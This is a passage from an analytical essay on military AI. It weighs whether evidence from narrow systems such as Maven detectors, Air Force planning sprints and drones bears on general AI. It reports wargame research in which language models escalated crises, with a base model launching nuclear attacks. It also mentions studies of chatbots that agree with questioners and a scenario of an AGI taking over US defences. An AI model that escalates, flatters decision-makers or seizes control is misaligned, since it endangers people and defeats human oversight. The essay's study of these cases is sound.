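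In US Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the throughput of a cell of more than 2,000, which seems to contradict Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. They could reply that throughput measures prediction and paperwork, and that the missing work may have moved to engineers, data labellers and lawyers. Settling the question would require counting those people too.

The underlying economic result also depends on a condition. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, model a choice between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on circumstances. Working out the risky payoff takes effort. They find that prediction and judgement are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". But the military argument stresses how difficult judgement is in war. If staffs can't work out what they want at all, better predictions may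 go unused. Human judgement would still be needed, but AI would not necessarily have raised its value.

The argument assumes that machines predict but do not set payoffs. The 2020 essay says the boom in AI was caused by machine learning, "not by progress toward automating or surpassing the human mind". The argument has to exclude AGI because a machine that could weigh outcomes as well as a general and a minister together would take over the task that was supposed to gain value. Such a machine might still lack the right to decide, but that would be an argument about authority instead of economics.

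Within those limits, Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is broad. They use "prediction" to cover translation and games as well as object recognition, so they did not mistake sensors for the whole of AI. They also say that AI's performance will vary from task to task, a qualification readers are likely to drop when they shorten the conclusion to "AI makes humans more important".

### From missile defence to ChatGPT

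In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) asks why AI succeeds in business but keeps disappointing armies. His main military case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could build the shield's software. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys that they could not check before the battle, and that they could not test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers had often repaired military software in the field, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

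Parnas was writing about hand-written software, and the AI he dismissed used formal logic and expert rules. Lindsay acknowledges that machine learning is different, but he still applies Parnas's objection to it because he thinks the objection rests on the unpredictability of war and the habits of defence organisations, which new software does not change. This is reasonable, since he identifies what the two cases share. The argument works better for Parnas's concerns about testing and surprise than for his complaint that hand-written rules are brittle.

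Lindsay then reviews eight conditions that the technology specialists Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks suited to machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large data sets, clear feedback, no long chains of reasoning that depend on common sense, and a problem that does not change quickly. War meets almost none of them. Tolerance for error seems the easiest to meet, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss. If AI speeds up war, as many expect, it will make the problem change faster and so undermine the software.

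Lindsay expects AI to work best in the parts of an armed force that most resemble an office, such as supply, personnel, medicine and administration, because peaceful institutions provide stable data and shared goals. He also doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category and recommends studying specific tasks. He accounts for loitering munitions and armed drones on battlefields by arguing that doctrine and routine make some combat problems regular enough to automate.

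In this article, "narrow" has a broader meaning than in earlier work. Lindsay equates narrow AI with machine learning and includes ChatGPT, reasoning that writing text also depends on statistical prediction. He calls AGI "still just science fiction". A language model that drafts orders, writes code and translates intercepts is therefore narrow in his sense, and a reader who takes "narrow" to mean built for a single task could easily misread him.

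### When "general-purpose" describes the technology

Other scholars draw conclusions about military AI without asking how any one system works. Economists use the term general-purpose technology for an invention, such as steam power or the computer, that spreads across an economy and leads to many others. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to armed forces, with electricity as their main case. They argue that such technologies have broad but delayed effects on military power, that many of these effects come indirectly through productivity in the wider economy, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain most. They then apply these findings to AI.

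Their conclusion about AI therefore rests mostly on evidence about electricity. That evidence is better than a drone trial for explaining why a country with a few brilliant prototypes may fall behind one with many trained engineers, but it can't show whether a language model will follow an order correctly.

The word "general" causes confusion here because a general-purpose technology need not contain any general-purpose machine. Image classifiers can change farming, medicine and warfare even though each one does a single job, and electricity changed all three without being intelligent. So calling AI a general-purpose technology is not a claim that AGI exists or is near. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, makes the distinction easier to see by describing AI as a family of general-purpose technologies. In his account, their effect on the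 military balance depends on social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors as well as technical ones.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, limits its subject to frontier models that can do a wide range of demanding intellectual work. It excludes narrow uses such as image recognition and the last stages of targeting, though it says the boundary is increasingly blurring. This limit is the reverse of Horowitz's and equally explicit. The paper's evidence includes interviews with senior national security figures, trends in computing, and older inventions such as the marine chronometer and the telegraph.

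They also use narrow systems as evidence, but only of progress. They cite a 2012 image-recognition network, software that learned Atari games, and the Go program AlphaGo, and conclude that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. That is a strong claim to base on a few famous successes. It also leaves open how often strategists can measure success, a question Goldfarb and Lindsay would raise.

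Ding and Dafoe expect delayed effects, but Pruet and colleagues describe a case in which change comes much sooner. As an illustration, not a forecast, they ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Advances that would otherwise have taken longer than the planned life of the newest US missile submarines could then arrive before the last of the twelve had made its first deployment. If AI did speed up research itself, the comparison with electricity would be weaker, because armed forces would have far less time to adapt. Pruet and colleagues work for a company that sells such systems, which is a reason to check their account of demand, though their list of technical uncertainties does not depend on it.

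### What later writers did with the scope conditions

If the confusion is common, later texts should repeat conclusions about narrow AI without their original qualifications. The evidence is mixed in four texts that use this literature to make claims about newer or more powerful systems.

Dafoe (2022) cites his work with Ding for the view that AI, as a general-purpose technology, will bring broad and deep changes that are hard to foresee. He then says that in the coming decades AI might transform wealth and power more than the nuclear or industrial revolutions did, and for this he refers to what machine-learning researchers expect. He therefore uses the historical argument from his work with Ding to support only the nearer-term claim.

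Payne's later work with language models, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), reviews earlier books and articles to introduce a simulation of nuclear crises. These include his 2021 argument that machines lack the body and emotions that shape human strategy. Payne warns that such works had to theorise about how AI would reason in a crisis, without data on actual AI decisions. The paper uses the older conclusions as background for a new test and does not extend them to language models.

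Lindsay himself extends the prediction-and-judgement argument to generative AI in his 2023 article, on the grounds that these models also work by statistical prediction. This reason is incomplete because it describes how a model computes its output, while the argument is about which part of a decision the output replaces. A model that predicts the next word can produce a list of war aims in order of importance. The list may be poor, and a commander may be wrong to accept it, but it replaces a part of the decision that the argument reserved for human judgement. Evidence about frontier models is needed to determine whether the argument survives this difficulty.

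Two years later, Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, addresses AGI directly. He repeats the main steps of the earlier argument: AI automates prediction, judgement guides the whole decision cycle, and automated warfare will depend even more on people. He drops the earlier exclusion of AGI and argues for doing so. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, and puts the chance that it will appear by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He relies on the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". According to Lindsay, today's language models still cannot make moral and institutional commitments.

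Haugeland was discussing rule-based AI, but his remark has since been applied to language models and to machines nobody has built. Lindsay recognizes the gap and asserts that the point still holds, but his short essay leaves little room to show it. He also treats whether a machine cares and how well it can reason as the same question. A machine might rank options by a government's stated values without caring about any of them, much as a chess program finds winning moves without wanting to win. Indifference could make such a machine untrustworthy in a war, but it doesn't show that nobody can build a machine that outperforms people at this reasoning. Lindsay also warns that companies that sell AI and officials who want larger budgets both gain from stories about superintelligence. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of mind.

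These four texts keep the limits, treat them as a reason for new research, or argue against them. No clear case has emerged of an outside author citing "Prediction and Judgment" for a claim about AGI without mentioning the condition. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because there are only four texts and two come from one of the argument's originators. Still, anyone who accuses the scholarly literature in general of this error should name an example.

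### Texts that begin with AGI

Writers on AGI face the opposite problem, because there is no such system to study. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) says he can't speak with confidence about how likely AGI is, and considers what would follow if someone built it. He expects it to give the country that develops it military advantages. A conditional argument like this doesn't need drones or chatbots as evidence that AGI is coming, but it still needs reasons for expecting those consequences.

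Zweibelson (2026) makes much stronger claims in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press. He expects AGI within about a decade and calls it an asymmetric weapon that exceeds even nuclear precedents. He defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. Others would call that superintelligence and use AGI for a system that only matches people. His definition makes the military consequences more dramatic, and it also means that evidence of a machine matching people would not be enough to establish AGI.

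His evidence about existing systems comes almost entirely from language models. He cites scores of about 42 to 44 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, and strong results on university entrance tests. He also cites surveys of experts and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, from which he borrows a comparison of today's AI to the atomic bomb and AGI to the thermonuclear bomb. He then imagines a model that can write one competitive doctoral thesis, copies of it that write a thousand, and later versions that write a million in an hour.

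Exam scores are decent evidence that models are gaining knowledge and reasoning ability. They are little evidence for Zweibelson's opening scenario, in which an American AGI takes over the country's defences in 2030 and destroys civilisation in a duel with its Chinese rival. That scenario also assumes that research skill turns into control over weapons, that the AGI would want such control, and that officials would hand it over, none of which exams measure. Zweibelson does distinguish present systems from AGI, and he calls strong AI "still theoretical".

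*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an essay written for *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, shifts more visibly between kinds of system. Rong and Hu are both at the National Defense University in Beijing, and Hu designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. An AI-assisted English translation, checked by a human editor, appeared on the online forum LessWrong. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, but Rong and Hu switch to the English abbreviation after the term's first use, and the translator takes this as a sign that they mean the more transformative idea.

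An editor's note introduces AGI as human-level intelligence. The essay later calls large language models "a representative form of AGI", which would mean that AGI already exists. Elsewhere it refers to AGI's future arrival and to people's lack of practical experience with it. These statements are consistent only if the meaning of AGI changes between them.

Rong and Hu's evidence about AGI also shifts between different kinds of systems. They list current uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis and logistics, to show that AGI will be more than an aid to existing weapons. They point to small and medium-sized countries buying drones after recent wars to suggest that AGI could set off an arms race. They question whether anyone should give AGI authority to fire, citing a wargame in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

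The drone comparison has some value, because cheap weapons do spread and software is easy to copy. But many drones need little AI, and buyers want them because they are cheap and effective. AGI might require enormous data centres, and would then spread quite differently. The wargame is more relevant, since it at least concerns systems that produce decisions, though it tested language models, not AGI.

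Rong and Hu reach a conclusion similar to Goldfarb and Lindsay's. They hold that war depends on "human nature", shaped by culture, history and values, which no AI technology can easily replicate, and that AI must remain under human control. But Goldfarb and Lindsay set AGI aside, whereas Rong and Hu apply their conclusion to it and do not explain why a machine on a par with humans would lack human nature.

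### The subjects in between

RAND Europe's report *Strategic competition in the age of AI* criticises debate for favouring autonomous weapons and AGI over other subjects. This is different from saying that people confuse the two, because a reader who can tell them apart could still hear very little about software that orders spare parts or summarises intelligence. Black similarly describes the usual focus on tactical uses, autonomous weapons and targeting as too narrow for questions of strategy.

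In September 2025 RAND published a collection on AGI by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, with Horowitz as one of the series editors. RAND also published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. Its title mentions only AI, but Pruet and colleagues list it beside the AGI collection as work on how advances toward AGI could affect international stability. Readers might cite the study as research on AGI if they know only that summary, or apply it to every kind of military software if they know only the title.

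The complaint applies more to public debate than to the works on prediction and institutions. Goldfarb and Lindsay put logistics and administration first among the jobs machines could take over, and Lindsay thinks these dull uses will change armed forces more than combat robots will. He also worries about surveillance and censorship, which neither camp discusses much. These uses offer plentiful data and, in a police state, agreement about the goal, so AI may work better against a government's own citizens than against a foreign army.

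## When does evidence about narrow systems support a conclusion about general AI?

Sceptics about AGI in war usually argue from machines that have already let soldiers down, such as detectors that missed tanks in the snow. Evidence of this kind can bear on more general systems, but only through an argument with a premise that writers tend to leave out. In full, the argument runs:

1. System C fails in condition K because of cause R.
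2. System G also has R.
3. Therefore G will fail in K.

C could be a perception model, K a snow-covered battlefield, R a lack of snow in the training images, and G a frontier model or AGI. Establishing the first premise requires finding out why C failed, which is harder than noticing that it did. The second premise requires knowledge of G. A writer who calls both systems "AI" can easily skip this premise, because it then seems obvious that AI has the faults of AI.

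Skipping this step can change the result considerably. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that R caused the failure and, independently, 50% sure that G has R. She should then be only about 40% confident that G will fail for the same reason. If she treated C and G as the same thing, she would replace the 50% with 100% and arrive at 80%. She also can't conclude that G will succeed in K if it lacks R, because it may fail for some other reason.

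A policy summary on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that AI has been prone to errors in the fields where people already use it, and that these errors are likely to appear in war, perhaps more often. It also says that little work has gone into understanding the errors. If so, nobody knows which property of these systems causes them or can check whether the next system has it.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine attributes four AI failures to deep learning's detachment from any understanding of the world. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had an object-recognition system that failed to detect marines who approached it doing somersaults or hiding under cardboard boxes. OpenAI's vision model CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck an "iPod" label on it. An amateur beat the Go program KataGo with a fairly simple encircling trick, and ChatGPT makes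 things up.

In this case, C is the DARPA detector, K is people moving in ways it did not expect, R is the lack of understanding, and G is any later system built on deep learning. Most texts leave out at least one of the two premises, but this one includes both. The first premise is weak because a narrower cause would explain the somersaults just as well. The detector may have learned only from pictures of people walking. If so, more varied pictures would fix the problem, and a model trained on a wider range of video might never have it. If the cause is a lack of understanding, the marines will always find another trick. The detector's failure doesn't show which explanation is correct. KataGo's loss supports the argument better, because KataGo was among the best Go programs in the world and still had a weakness that an amateur could exploit.

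The second premise depends on what causes R. If R comes from a technique, the question is how G works. If R comes from war or from the organisation that uses the machine, G's design hardly matters, and the question is whether G will meet the same circumstances. The cause can also be an ordinary malfunction. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a test in which an autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned, and headed for the towing boat's captain, who ended up in the water. A far more intelligent boat with the same faulty switch could do the same.

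### Classifiers in unfamiliar conditions

An analysis from the Hoover Institution describes automatic target recognition as the source of almost every AI-enabled military system, so doubts naturally start there too. Project Maven's detectors have the longest public record. Developers adapted them from models trained to recognise wedding cakes and bridal veils. Manson, who has written a book about the project, recounts in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that in early field use the detectors mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus.

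Reports of their early accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into combat trials. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The two figures may come from different places or months, but both could be true of the same software if the video contained few real targets.

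In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Nordot gives the same figures for tanks and adds that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Neither account gives the analysts' accuracy in snow, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

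The figures of 60 and 84 describe software that is at least two years old, and later official statements do not replace them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's computer-vision work in 2022. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the programme's achievements, but gives no score. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also drawn up criteria for accrediting imagery models and accredited two. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted 40% more imagery in a year, which measures volume, not accuracy. There seems to be no newer public comparison with human analysts.

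The war in Ukraine is good evidence of the cause. Manson tells Bateman that when Russia invaded in February 2022, nobody had adapted Maven's models to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff collected more satellite images, pressed contractors to retrain the models overnight, and used the long column of tanks outside Kyiv as training material. The 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians by May, and it passed 267 on its record day, according to Kraus. So R was largely a lack of suitable training images, and engineers could reduce it within weeks. But if the 30% for snow that Bloomberg reported two years later came from a recent test, they didn't eliminate it.

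This cause applies only partly to frontier models. They learn from much wider data, which includes plenty of snow, and Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, identifies the low cost of moving them to a new domain as what separates them from older machine learning. But every data set leaves something out. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's planning experiments, warns in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that language models may not have been trained on military jargon and acronyms.

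The sceptics' best reply is that all learned systems have this weakness in some form. CLIP is evidence for this, since it learned from an enormous range of captioned pictures and a paper label still fooled it. A sceptic can therefore expect a frontier model to do worse where conditions differ from its training, and expect enemies to look for such conditions. But this evidence doesn't show that a frontier model would fail in the same particular way, let alone that the 60% figure would apply to it.

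Whether a given accuracy is good enough also depends on how the system will be used. Some American planners would accept weak detectors in a naval war, reasoning that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared combat zone. Suppose a detector flags 60% of warships and 20% of other vessels (the second figure is invented). In a busy strait where one vessel in 50 is a warship, about 6% of its alarms would be correct. In a cleared zone where nine in ten are warships, about 96% would be. The same software would be useless in the strait but good enough for some commanders in the cleared zone. They could not, however, use the detector to confirm that civilian ships had left.

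### Too little data from war

Goldfarb and Lindsay stress that wars are rare and unlike one another, which will be true for any machine that has to learn from them. How much this matters depends on what the machine has to learn. There is no great shortage of data on what things look like. The Pentagon collected huge numbers of images of Chinese ships in peacetime, and the war in Ukraine showed how quickly fighting can supply more image data. Data on outcomes is much scarcer. For example, there is no large set of invasions of Taiwan from which a machine could learn how often the defence holds.

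Royal Australian Air Force teaching material states flatly that general-purpose models "do not meet battlefield requirements". That may be right, but the material gives students no test result to support the claim. One reason for doubt is that newer software can use facts supplied when it is run, without having learned them from past battles. In the Air Force's experiment of September 2025, the planning tools and the human participants worked from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed. This worked well, but it made the tools dependent on the accuracy of the briefing. In a real war, those probabilities would partly be guesses, and the enemy would be trying to make them wrong.

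People also plan wars from very few examples, so scarce data can't show that a machine that reasoned as well as people would be useless. But it does make such a machine hard to check, because testers have as few past wars to work with as developers do. This difficulty applies to AGI at least as strongly as to a tank detector, which testers can try out on tanks.

### Judgement, and the Air Force's planning experiments

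The claim that machines lack judgement is harder to test, because judgement can mean taking everything relevant into account or deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) provide evidence mainly about the first. Companies and a military coding team build planning software, and crews then work with and without it. In the first sprint, crews provided a baseline by starting with only their usual tools and training, according to Executive Gov (2025).

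| Sprint | Task | With software | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, first half of 2025 | Decisions in a combat scenario | Reportedly seven times faster, with no more mistakes | Baseline |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to known targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all of them workable | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plans across air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool | About 19 minutes; 48% workable |

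The second sprint's figures come from Major General Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, the software was about 400 times faster per plan than humans. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives an example of what went wrong, a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

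The general's explanation for this apparent lack of judgement is that the developers didn't have time in two weeks to build in every factor. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A missing variable is a fault in one program that other programs, narrow or general, may not share. The department also says the software was about as accurate as people. This is compatible with the general's complaint, since people's plans don't always work either.

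The third sprint produced the most striking figures, which should also be read with the most caution. Ohlund himself gave several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under stress. Many participants knew air operations but not the other fields, and one enlisted airman had two years' training. The company with the best tool had cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance beforehand. Writing such plans is one of 13 steps towards an order a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for use.

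Two further problems weaken the comparison. The Air Force compared the best tool's score of 97% with an average of 48% for people. The simulation also did not fully include weather. Henley reports that staff added its effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays. Cloud had spoiled the general's example in July, so the September score isn't evidence that the developers had fixed that kind of error.

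It is also unclear what "AI" meant in these experiments. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack from 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund mentions agentic workflows and large language models, while a colleague credits machine learning and "some solid coding". One participating company, Raft, combined software agents with language models of different sizes, according to *Raft's Agentic AI Battle Management Capability Showcased by US Air Force* (Defense and Munitions). The Air Force's call for participants (FedOps, 2026) invites many approaches to "AI/automation". The Air Force has not named the company behind the 97% score or said what sort of program produced it. The program could have been a language model, a conventional search through possible routes and weapons, or both. Neither the score nor July's mistakes can therefore be cited as proof of how well frontier models plan.

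This remains unclear after another sprint in September 2026. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes measurements of operators' workload and a government-owned program that runs rival companies' tools side by side, but reports no new scores for the plans.

None of the sprints tested judgement about what outcomes are worth, because people supplied the commander's intent. On this kind of judgement, sceptics have better evidence than examples from detectors, such as the tanks in the snow. Advisers to the Pentagon have pointed Manson to research in which chatbots tended to agree with the questioner and to favour escalation. Some officials hope to counter this by instructing a model to check its own answer for escalation before giving it. If the research is sound, it is direct evidence about language models.

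### Slow organisations

Armed forces have often been slow to use AI that they already had. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia, among the first to receive Maven's software, found it useless and disconnected it. The reason was partly technical. Manson explains to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. Old computer systems and security checks also hindered its use. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes a related problem across imagery intelligence, where analysts' craft advanced but agencies never built it into models and shared data systems.

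The second premise is easy to defend here because a frontier model enters the same organisation. A Pentagon official said in 2025 that fewer than 50,000 of the department's 3 million people, under 2%, used any form of AI at work, according to The War Zone. In April 2025, government auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan for linking sensors and commanders across the services, and that restrictive data rules were hindering the work, CSIS notes. Such obstacles also affect language models. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, the department's research chief said he could not simply turn on other models, because each one takes a lot of work to install on classified networks.

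Still, militaries have adopted AI systems at different speeds. Maven began in April 2017 and reached what Kraus considers its breakthrough in Ukraine in 2022, about five years later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and by March 2026, 16 months later, US forces were using it in the war with Iran. Claude had an easier start because Maven Smart System already had data feeds and trained users. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that it had about 80,000 a year later, though this relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO acquired its own version in spring 2025, and it reached full technical operational capability in June 2026, according to NATO (2026).

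In his foreword to Layton's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), Group Captain Jerome Reid of the Australian air force conceded that an AI-enabled battlefield might seem "almost science fiction". He still wanted work to begin at once, because armed forces take so long to reorient themselves. Sceptics can rightly add that past practice is the only record of adoption anyone has, and it is a better guide than a vendor's forecast. That record gives reason to expect delay, but two cases with such different timings aren't enough to estimate how long the delay will be.

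AGI might also change the causes of delay. A system that wrote its own interface software and prepared its own security documents would save years of work, but an official would still have to approve it and soldiers would still have to trust it. The War Zone reported that in a DARPA test some years ago, a fighter pilot switched off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

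### Terrain, supply and countermeasures

The remaining sceptical argument doesn't depend on any fault in AI. Mountains, mud, fuel and the enemy limit any technology. For example, an infrared seeker can't see through thick cloud, however intelligent the planner who chose it. Because these limits come from physics and war, they nearly always apply to frontier models and AGI as well as to narrow systems.

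Bad information is another such cause. Global Security Review suggests that outdated intelligence and the fog of war were more to blame than AI for a US strike that went wrong beside a school. That is a commentator's guess, but old data will mislead any system that cannot detect that it is old.

Intelligence can still improve the choices people make within these limits. A better planner, for example, picks a different weapon on a cloudy day. Enemies can jam the radio links that control drones, so the United States is trying to build drones that find their targets without a link. These drones depend more on target recognition, which Manson says has not succeeded on them. She partly blames late software, the difficulty of fitting it to many types of drone, and companies that preferred their own algorithms to Maven's. A single disappointing project can involve technical problems, enemy action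 and bureaucracy, so a critic who uses it to draw a conclusion about AGI has to say which of these caused the poor results.

Supply also limits what software can achieve. The United States can't match China's shipbuilding, but it makes many jet skis, and a programme once called Whiplash has been turning them into armed autonomous boats. The number of boats will depend on factory output. The US commander in the Pacific has spoken of using masses of unmanned machines to defend Taiwan and gain about a month for other forces and for diplomacy. That would be valuable, but the aim is modest compared with predictions about AGI.

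A countermeasure that defeats a narrow system will work against a general one only if both depend on what it attacks. Jamming blocks radio links, so it works against any machine that needs one. Hiding in a cardboard box exploits the way a particular system recognises people, and may not fool a system that recognises them differently. Even where the limits of narrow systems apply to general AI, they don't show that it would make little difference. Nuclear weapons also need fuel, aircraft and bases, but they still changed the balance of power.

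### What success with drones and detectors shows

Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in reverse. They see a narrow system succeed because of some strength, assume that general AI will have more of it, and conclude that general AI would bring decisive advantage. Drones are the usual example. Manson expects Ukraine and Russia to make about four million each in 2026, and says that fully autonomous drones are much harder to build than the ones now used in Ukraine. Much of the current drones' success comes from their low price, which AGI may not share. They also haven't been decisive in any simple sense, because both sides have them.

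Success in finding targets is more relevant to general AI, but it is also not enough to support a conclusion. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and about 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson's figures in GZERO Media (2026). She adds that people have become less able to check the results. Kraus reports that one officer described rapidly agreeing with the software as "Accept. Accept. Accept." US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and, by Manson's count, over 12,000 by early April.

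These totals measure a force's activity. Bateman, who once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalls that such numbers have misled the Pentagon before, when it treated body counts as evidence of progress. Manson's counterexample is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where Moscow misjudged its opponent's will to fight. A faster detector would have found more Ukrainian vehicles but would not have corrected that misjudgment. AGI might do better at such questions, but target counts are not evidence that it would.

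As sceptics point out, no battlefield evidence supports forecasts about AGI, so people should be much less confident in predicting that it will bring decisive advantage. The same lack of evidence rules out confident predictions that it will fail. Forecasters can still propose a mechanism by which AGI might affect war and look for evidence about its parts. For example, if Pruet and colleagues are right that AI might speed up research on undersea sensing, strategists would learn more from measuring the speed of that research than from studying drones.

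### Does narrow AI have a ceiling?

Some sceptics think no general system will ever exist for these conclusions to apply to. An article in Military Strategy Magazine sets out this view using the work of J. Mark Bishop, an AI researcher who argued in 2021 that computation can never produce human understanding. If he is right, target recognition and other applications will keep improving but will always be prone to stupid and perhaps catastrophic mistakes, and AI will stay narrow because no system will transfer knowledge freely from one field to another. The article is agnostic about Bishop's argument but says strategists should stop assuming it is wrong.

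Bishop relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering Chinese messages. His answers make sense to people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

Philosophers still dispute Searle's Chinese room argument. But even if it is sound, strategists can't use it to set a limit on what machines can do, because the machine in Searle's story gives answers as good as a native speaker's and lacks only understanding. To get such a limit, Bishop has to add that performance without understanding will eventually break down, especially when a system moves to a new field. Tests can count for or against that claim, because it is about how machines behave.

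Some of the evidence counts against Bishop's claim. Hickey cites work in which GPT-4 navigated a map and drew a picture in typesetting code without being trained to do either. But Hickey works for OpenAI, and GPT-4's training data is so vast that outsiders can't easily verify what it left out. Failures like CLIP's and KataGo's support Bishop's claim. At most, the evidence shows that transfer between fields is possible but unreliable, not that it can't improve.

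"Narrow AI cannot grow into general AI" is also plainly true in one sense, since nobody will get AGI by improving a tank detector. But the language models now in Maven did not develop from its detectors, so a limit on how far detectors can improve would not be evidence of a limit on the models. Using "narrow" loosely hides this distinction. Manson's book calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool", and when Texas Public Radio's interviewer asked about its limits, she listed bias and declining accuracy along with hallucination and chatbots that escalate. Hallucination and escalation are faults of systems that can also translate, write code and summarise intelligence.

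Even if Bishop is right that machines will always make stupid mistakes, the remaining question, as the article concedes, is how likely they are to make them. People make stupid mistakes too, and in the Air Force's hardest planning test, fewer than half of the plans people made would have worked. A commander choosing between a staff and a program needs to know how often and how badly each goes wrong on the job in question.

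## When does evidence about language models support a conclusion about weapons and targeting?

Findings about a language model support a conclusion about a weapon or targeting system only if the researcher knows why the model behaved as it did and the system shares that cause. An argument that starts from a tank detector needs the same two premises. The second premise is easier to meet when the targeting system contains the language model itself, but the model's job in that system also matters. Findings about chatbots are tempting to use as evidence about military AI in general because language models are much easier to study than weapons. Any researcher can put the same question to a commercial model thousands of times, but few outsiders can test a missile-defence program or a targeting platform.

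Two cases test the argument. In the first, language models played national leaders in simulated crises and often escalated them. In the second, a missile hit a school in Iran, and many people suspected that a chatbot was involved.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. Each simulation had eight fictional countries, all played by copies of one model. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences each day, and the summary went into the next day's prompt. The researchers ran every model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion,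 a cyberattack or no incident.

To measure escalation, they sorted the actions into six classes, from de-escalation (*x* = 1) to nuclear attack (*x* = 6), and gave each class a score of 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4. De-escalation scores −2, military posturing 4 and a nuclear attack 60, so one nuclear attack counts as much as 15 acts of posturing.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. When there was no initial incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare in that scenario, at about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and none for GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, but they made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions. One of its explanations for a nuclear attack ended, "We have it! Let's use it." A base model has learned only to continue text, and its developer has not trained it to follow instructions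 or avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues reported GPT-4-Base's results separately because companies do not normally deploy such models. The statement that "AI" launched nuclear weapons in a wargame leaves out this distinction.

"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" describes its study as a proof of concept and warns analysts against extrapolating from it. The researchers did not know why the models escalated. One guess was that the models had learned from scholarly writing, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down.

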